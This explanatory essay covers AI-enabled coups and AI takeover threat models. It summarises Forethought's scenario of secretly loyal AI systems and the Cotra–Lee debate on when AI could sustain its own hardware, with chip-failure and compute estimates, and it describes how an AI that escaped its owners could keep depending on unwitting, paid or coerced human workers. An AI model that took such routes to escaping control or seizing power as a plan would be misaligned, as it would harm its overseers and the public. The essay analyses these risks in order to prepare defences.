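In a study for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say they think company leaders, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI, even in an established democracy. Such leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey a single person, or build systems that seem to serve the public but are secretly loyal to someone. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or break into other people's military systems.

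These routes can reinforce one another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems, leaving nobody on the project who might object or tell the press. The executive then orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation designs other systems, some of which the army eventually buys. When the executive attempts a coup, strikes and civil disobedience have little effect, because AI can do the strikers' jobs.

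All of this requires AI far more capable than any available when Forethought published the study in 2025, and the military route also requires robots that can replace soldiers. Even then, the owners of compute would have to deal with the government of the country where their chips are. They would also need suppliers and repair workers, unless machines could do that work. A company's leaders also answer to a board and, usually, to shareholders, but both may learn about a secret project too late.

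A president or a general may already command an army but usually has to get chips and models from private companies, which could refuse. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. This would deliberately give several owners a veto. The check would fail if the head of state could legally force the companies to obey, or if the companies' leaders were part of the plot. The worst case is probably an alliance between a government and the companies that own most of its country's compute, because each would remove the other's main obstacle.

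Forethought's other proposals would restore some of the resistance that human workers now provide. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders search the models for secret loyalties, and publish information about how they use their compute. The researchers expect pressure on AI to follow laws and ethical rules, so they don't think it will be blindly obedient by default. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to a coup, but expect some to be hard to remove.

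If these measures work, AI soldiers could be harder to misuse than human ones. When a human army receives an illegal order, some units may obey and others refuse, and whether a coup succeeds depends on how many obey. Copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, so the whole army refuses if the model's training holds and obeys if someone has corrupted it.

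## Could AI keep its hardware running without human workers?

An AI that controlled every data center in the world would no longer need an owner's permission to run. But somebody would still have to supply electricity, fix the cooling and make new chips as the old ones failed, and today people do nearly all of this work. An AI could therefore escape the owners' control long before it could manage without human workers.

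In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" for a group of AI systems, along with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs that wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop running.

Ability alone doesn't meet this definition. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, and those people died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to be short because chipmakers and AI companies would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

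### What the machines need

Electricity and cooling are the most urgent needs, since a data center's backup generators run only as long as they have fuel. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the buildings and one another. The AIs could at first grow by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects those savings to run out eventually. The AIs would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power plants. They would also need everything these industries buy, including the lithography machines that only one company makes.

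AI already makes some repair decisions, while people do the physical work. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google had run for six months in more than 50 clusters of AI machines. It works out which of a faulty machine's 100 or more replaceable parts has failed and tells a technician what to do. If several attempts fail, an expert technician takes over. The system cut downtime by 18% on machines with GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, and by 16% on machines with TPUs.

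Repairs can also depend on people outside the data center. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where, within six months, automation cut the time to check a machine from 29 hours to less than 5. The total repair time still depended mainly on when outside firms could service the chips.

These repairs take few people. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses data from Meta to estimate that an H100 fails once every 50,000 hours, or about six years. A site with a million H100s would therefore have about 480 failures a day. If a technician can fix four machines a day, the site needs 120 technicians on duty. The 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 2,400.

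In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk magazine, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. Nearly all of them must work away from the computers that run it, in power stations, mines, chip factories and the companies that supply them.

### How quickly would the chips run out?

If nobody made new chips, the number of instances would fall along with the number of working chips:

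chips left = chips at the start × (1 − share lost each year)^years

Estimates of the share of chips lost each year differ widely. Meta recorded 148 GPU failures and 72 failures of the attached memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. TrendForce puts this at about 9% a year. Some of these chips probably still worked, because restarting a job on the same hardware often clears a fault. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which restarts fixed 23% of failures and another in which they fixed 73%.

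*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, assumes that 30% of computing power is lost each year. The figure comes from Titan, a supercomputer whose GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing, but that average probably leaves out the GPUs that never failed. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,220 failures among 19,319 of Titan's older GPUs over nearly seven years, or 22%. Titan's operators replaced some of the others before they could fail, so the true failure rate was higher than this count suggests, but probably well below 30% a year.

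Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives an even shorter useful life for an AI chip, one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces a similar claim to an anonymous interview, apparently the kind investors pay for. The longer estimates are better supported. Google has kept TPUs running at full load for seven or eight years, as Fortune (2025) also reports.

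But all these machines had people looking after them. One failed part usually stops the whole machine, and that part is often not the GPU's processor. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes of interruptions in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU processors caused only 7% of them, while memory, connections, storage drives and network cables caused far more. If nobody replaced a dead drive, the eight working GPUs in the same machine could be useless.

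IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, many of which needed the manufacturer's help, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). With no repairs at all, those rates would remove between 22% and 46% of the hardware in a year. A 30% loss is therefore a reasonable guess for a world with no repairs, and 9% for one where robots can do the simple ones but nobody makes new chips. Starting from 10 million instances, and assuming that the power stays on, these are the results:

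| Years without new chips | 9% lost each year | 30% lost each year | 30% lost, with better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1 | 9.1 million | 7 million | 21 million |
| 2 | 8.3 million | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| 3 | 7.5 million | 3.4 million | 31 million |
| 4 | 6.9 million | 2.4 million | 26 million |
| 5 | 6.2 million | 1.7 million | 18 million |

The last column assumes that software triples the number of instances per chip in the first year, doubles it in the second, and then adds 50% in the third, 20% in the fourth and nothing in the fifth. The total number of instances rises for three years and then falls. With no further software gains after the fifth year, it would drop below a million in about nine more years.

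If AIs lost 30% of their chips each year, each remaining chip would have to run 43% more instances every year to keep the total constant. Efficiency has recently improved much faster than that, but developers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments. AIs with a shrinking supply would have to take chips away from other work to run experiments.

The real decline would be less smooth. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the computing power in use at any time is less than a year old. Titan's chips failed most often at about three and a half years old, so if newer chips age in the same way, a large part of the stock could fail within a short period.

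Old chips would still be worth salvaging. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a system of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, bought for about $60 each, that ran a model with 70 billion weights at about 1,500 tokens a second, enough for 43 instances at 35 tokens a second each. Eight H100s produced 13 times as many tokens a second, so the old chips would need far more electricity and repair work to run the same number of instances.

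### How many chips does one capable AI need?

Whether the surviving chips could support a recovery depends on how much computing power each AI needs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes imagines an otherwise empty world with one AI server, a solar cell and a robot that the AI controls remotely. The robot builds a crude second robot out of old car parts, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling. He concedes that this would fail if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end chips, because a thousand robots would need 10 million chips long before they could make any of their own.

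Byrnes thinks a human-level AI would need far less than that. He estimates that the brain's synapses pass on 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second, and that imitating one signal takes about 1 FLOP. He considers the resulting 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit, because a program could do what the brain's circuits do without simulating every cell. Similarly, a laptop needs far less computation to multiply two numbers than to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator.

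One RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from early 2023 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once developers had spent a few years making the software efficient.

Other estimates are much higher. Joe Carlsmith's central figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, although the site set a lower standard for human-level AI than Byrnes did. If a million H100s survived and each delivered 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a fifth of its full speed on 16-bit numbers, they could run:

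| Estimate | FLOP/s per AI | H100s per AI | AIs on a million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 | 0.5 | 2 million |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 5 | 200,000 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 3 × 10^17 | 1,500 | 670 |

Two million capable AIs might be able to run a small industrial economy if they had enough robots, but it is hard to see how 670 could, even if each used a simpler autopilot to help control dozens of robots.

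Today's frontier agents each use between a quarter and all of a recent Nvidia chip, which is much closer to Byrnes's estimate than to the forecasters'. But these agents can't run a factory, and the first ones that can may have to reason for much longer. In 2024, after a reader pointed to people who had memorised thousands of books, Byrnes raised his upper limit for the information stored in a brain from 10 gigabytes to 100, but kept his overall estimate. Two H100s could hold 100 gigabytes, but one gaming card could not.

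If Byrnes is even roughly right, the chips that survived the first few years could run a large AI workforce, and the AIs would have a much greater shortage of robots than of computing power.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist by early 2031 and more likely than not will by early 2036. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance by 2046. His median estimate is 50 years, or about 2076, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

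Cotra and Lee disagree first about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because the AI that controls them isn't good enough, and AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are a problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right amount of force, and a human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Lee expects that even after a humanoid robot with all these abilities exists, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

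Cotra answers that once everyone agrees robot bodies are good enough, we should extrapolate the growth in production, as we do for solar panels. If production starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles annually, making 5 million takes about nine years and making 100 million takes 13 to 14. Her date is therefore plausible if a few million robots are enough, as she suggests. If the AIs need 100 million, production has to triple every year to meet her date.

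Repairs could undo much of this growth. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee gives the example of a robot that returns to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor. If each repair takes a week and costs $3,000, the same robot needs about seven months to pay for itself. Without humans, other robots would have to do the repairs, and if robots spent all their time on repairs, their population could not grow.

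Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra expects developers to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. She also expects AI to get much better at learning unfamiliar work by trial and error. Her answer seems strong for the chip factories, where a lot of money is at stake, but weaker for their thousands of obscure suppliers.

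Lee's best argument is about these suppliers. For most jobs, he expects companies to buy a cheap specialised machine that does 95% to 99% of the work and hire a person for the rest. This makes financial sense for each company, but it means every mine and warehouse still needs people. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks, much as one kind of AI model learned to code, write essays and hold conversations at around the same time.

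Cotra also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots. Very capable systems could direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology within a year or two, but argues that such forecasts need more thought about the physical work involved. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks developing it could take decades.

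A ten-year timeline requires good robots, rapid production, cheap repairs and automated supply chains by 2036, or some way to do without them. Lee's later dates for full self-sufficiency seem more likely, but he agrees with Cotra that AI could run a society much earlier if people carried out its instructions.

### People who follow an AI's instructions

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to direct human workers before it fully automates factories, because directing workers only requires AI to think better. They argue that AI could bring ordinary manual workers up to the standard of the best and raise physical output tenfold within a few years, although regulation and people's reluctance to adapt could slow this down.

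Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra asks whether a few thousand workers might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the work is too spread out for that and guesses it would take tens of millions of workers.

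These workers would have much less bargaining power than the experts they replaced. If only one engineer knows how to fix a certain machine in a chip factory, that engineer can demand a lot or refuse to help. If the AI has that knowledge, almost anyone who can do the physical work can take the engineer's place. The workers would also know less about what they were contributing to, because a technician told to replace a cable can't tell what the machine will be used for.

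An AI in control might not have to recruit most of the people it needed, because tens of millions already support it through ordinary jobs and it could leave them there. Like the owners of the chips, these workers could stop the AI only if they noticed what was happening, agreed to stop it and acted. A general strike at power stations would also cut off electricity to homes and hospitals. Cotra accepts that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for essential physical work.

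Automation would leave fewer human workers, making it easier for an AI to pay or force them to cooperate. Paying 2,400 repair technicians $500,000 each would cost $1.2 billion a year, about 3% of what Anthropic was spending on computing power and infrastructure in late 2026. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a few who help willingly or under threat could be enough.

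A smaller workforce could also organise a strike more easily, but the strike's effect would depend on which jobs the strikers did. If chips fail at 30% a year without repairs, the AI would lose only about 3% of its chips in a month-long strike by every technician. But if a data center has its own power plant, the plant's operators could shut down the whole data center on the first day.
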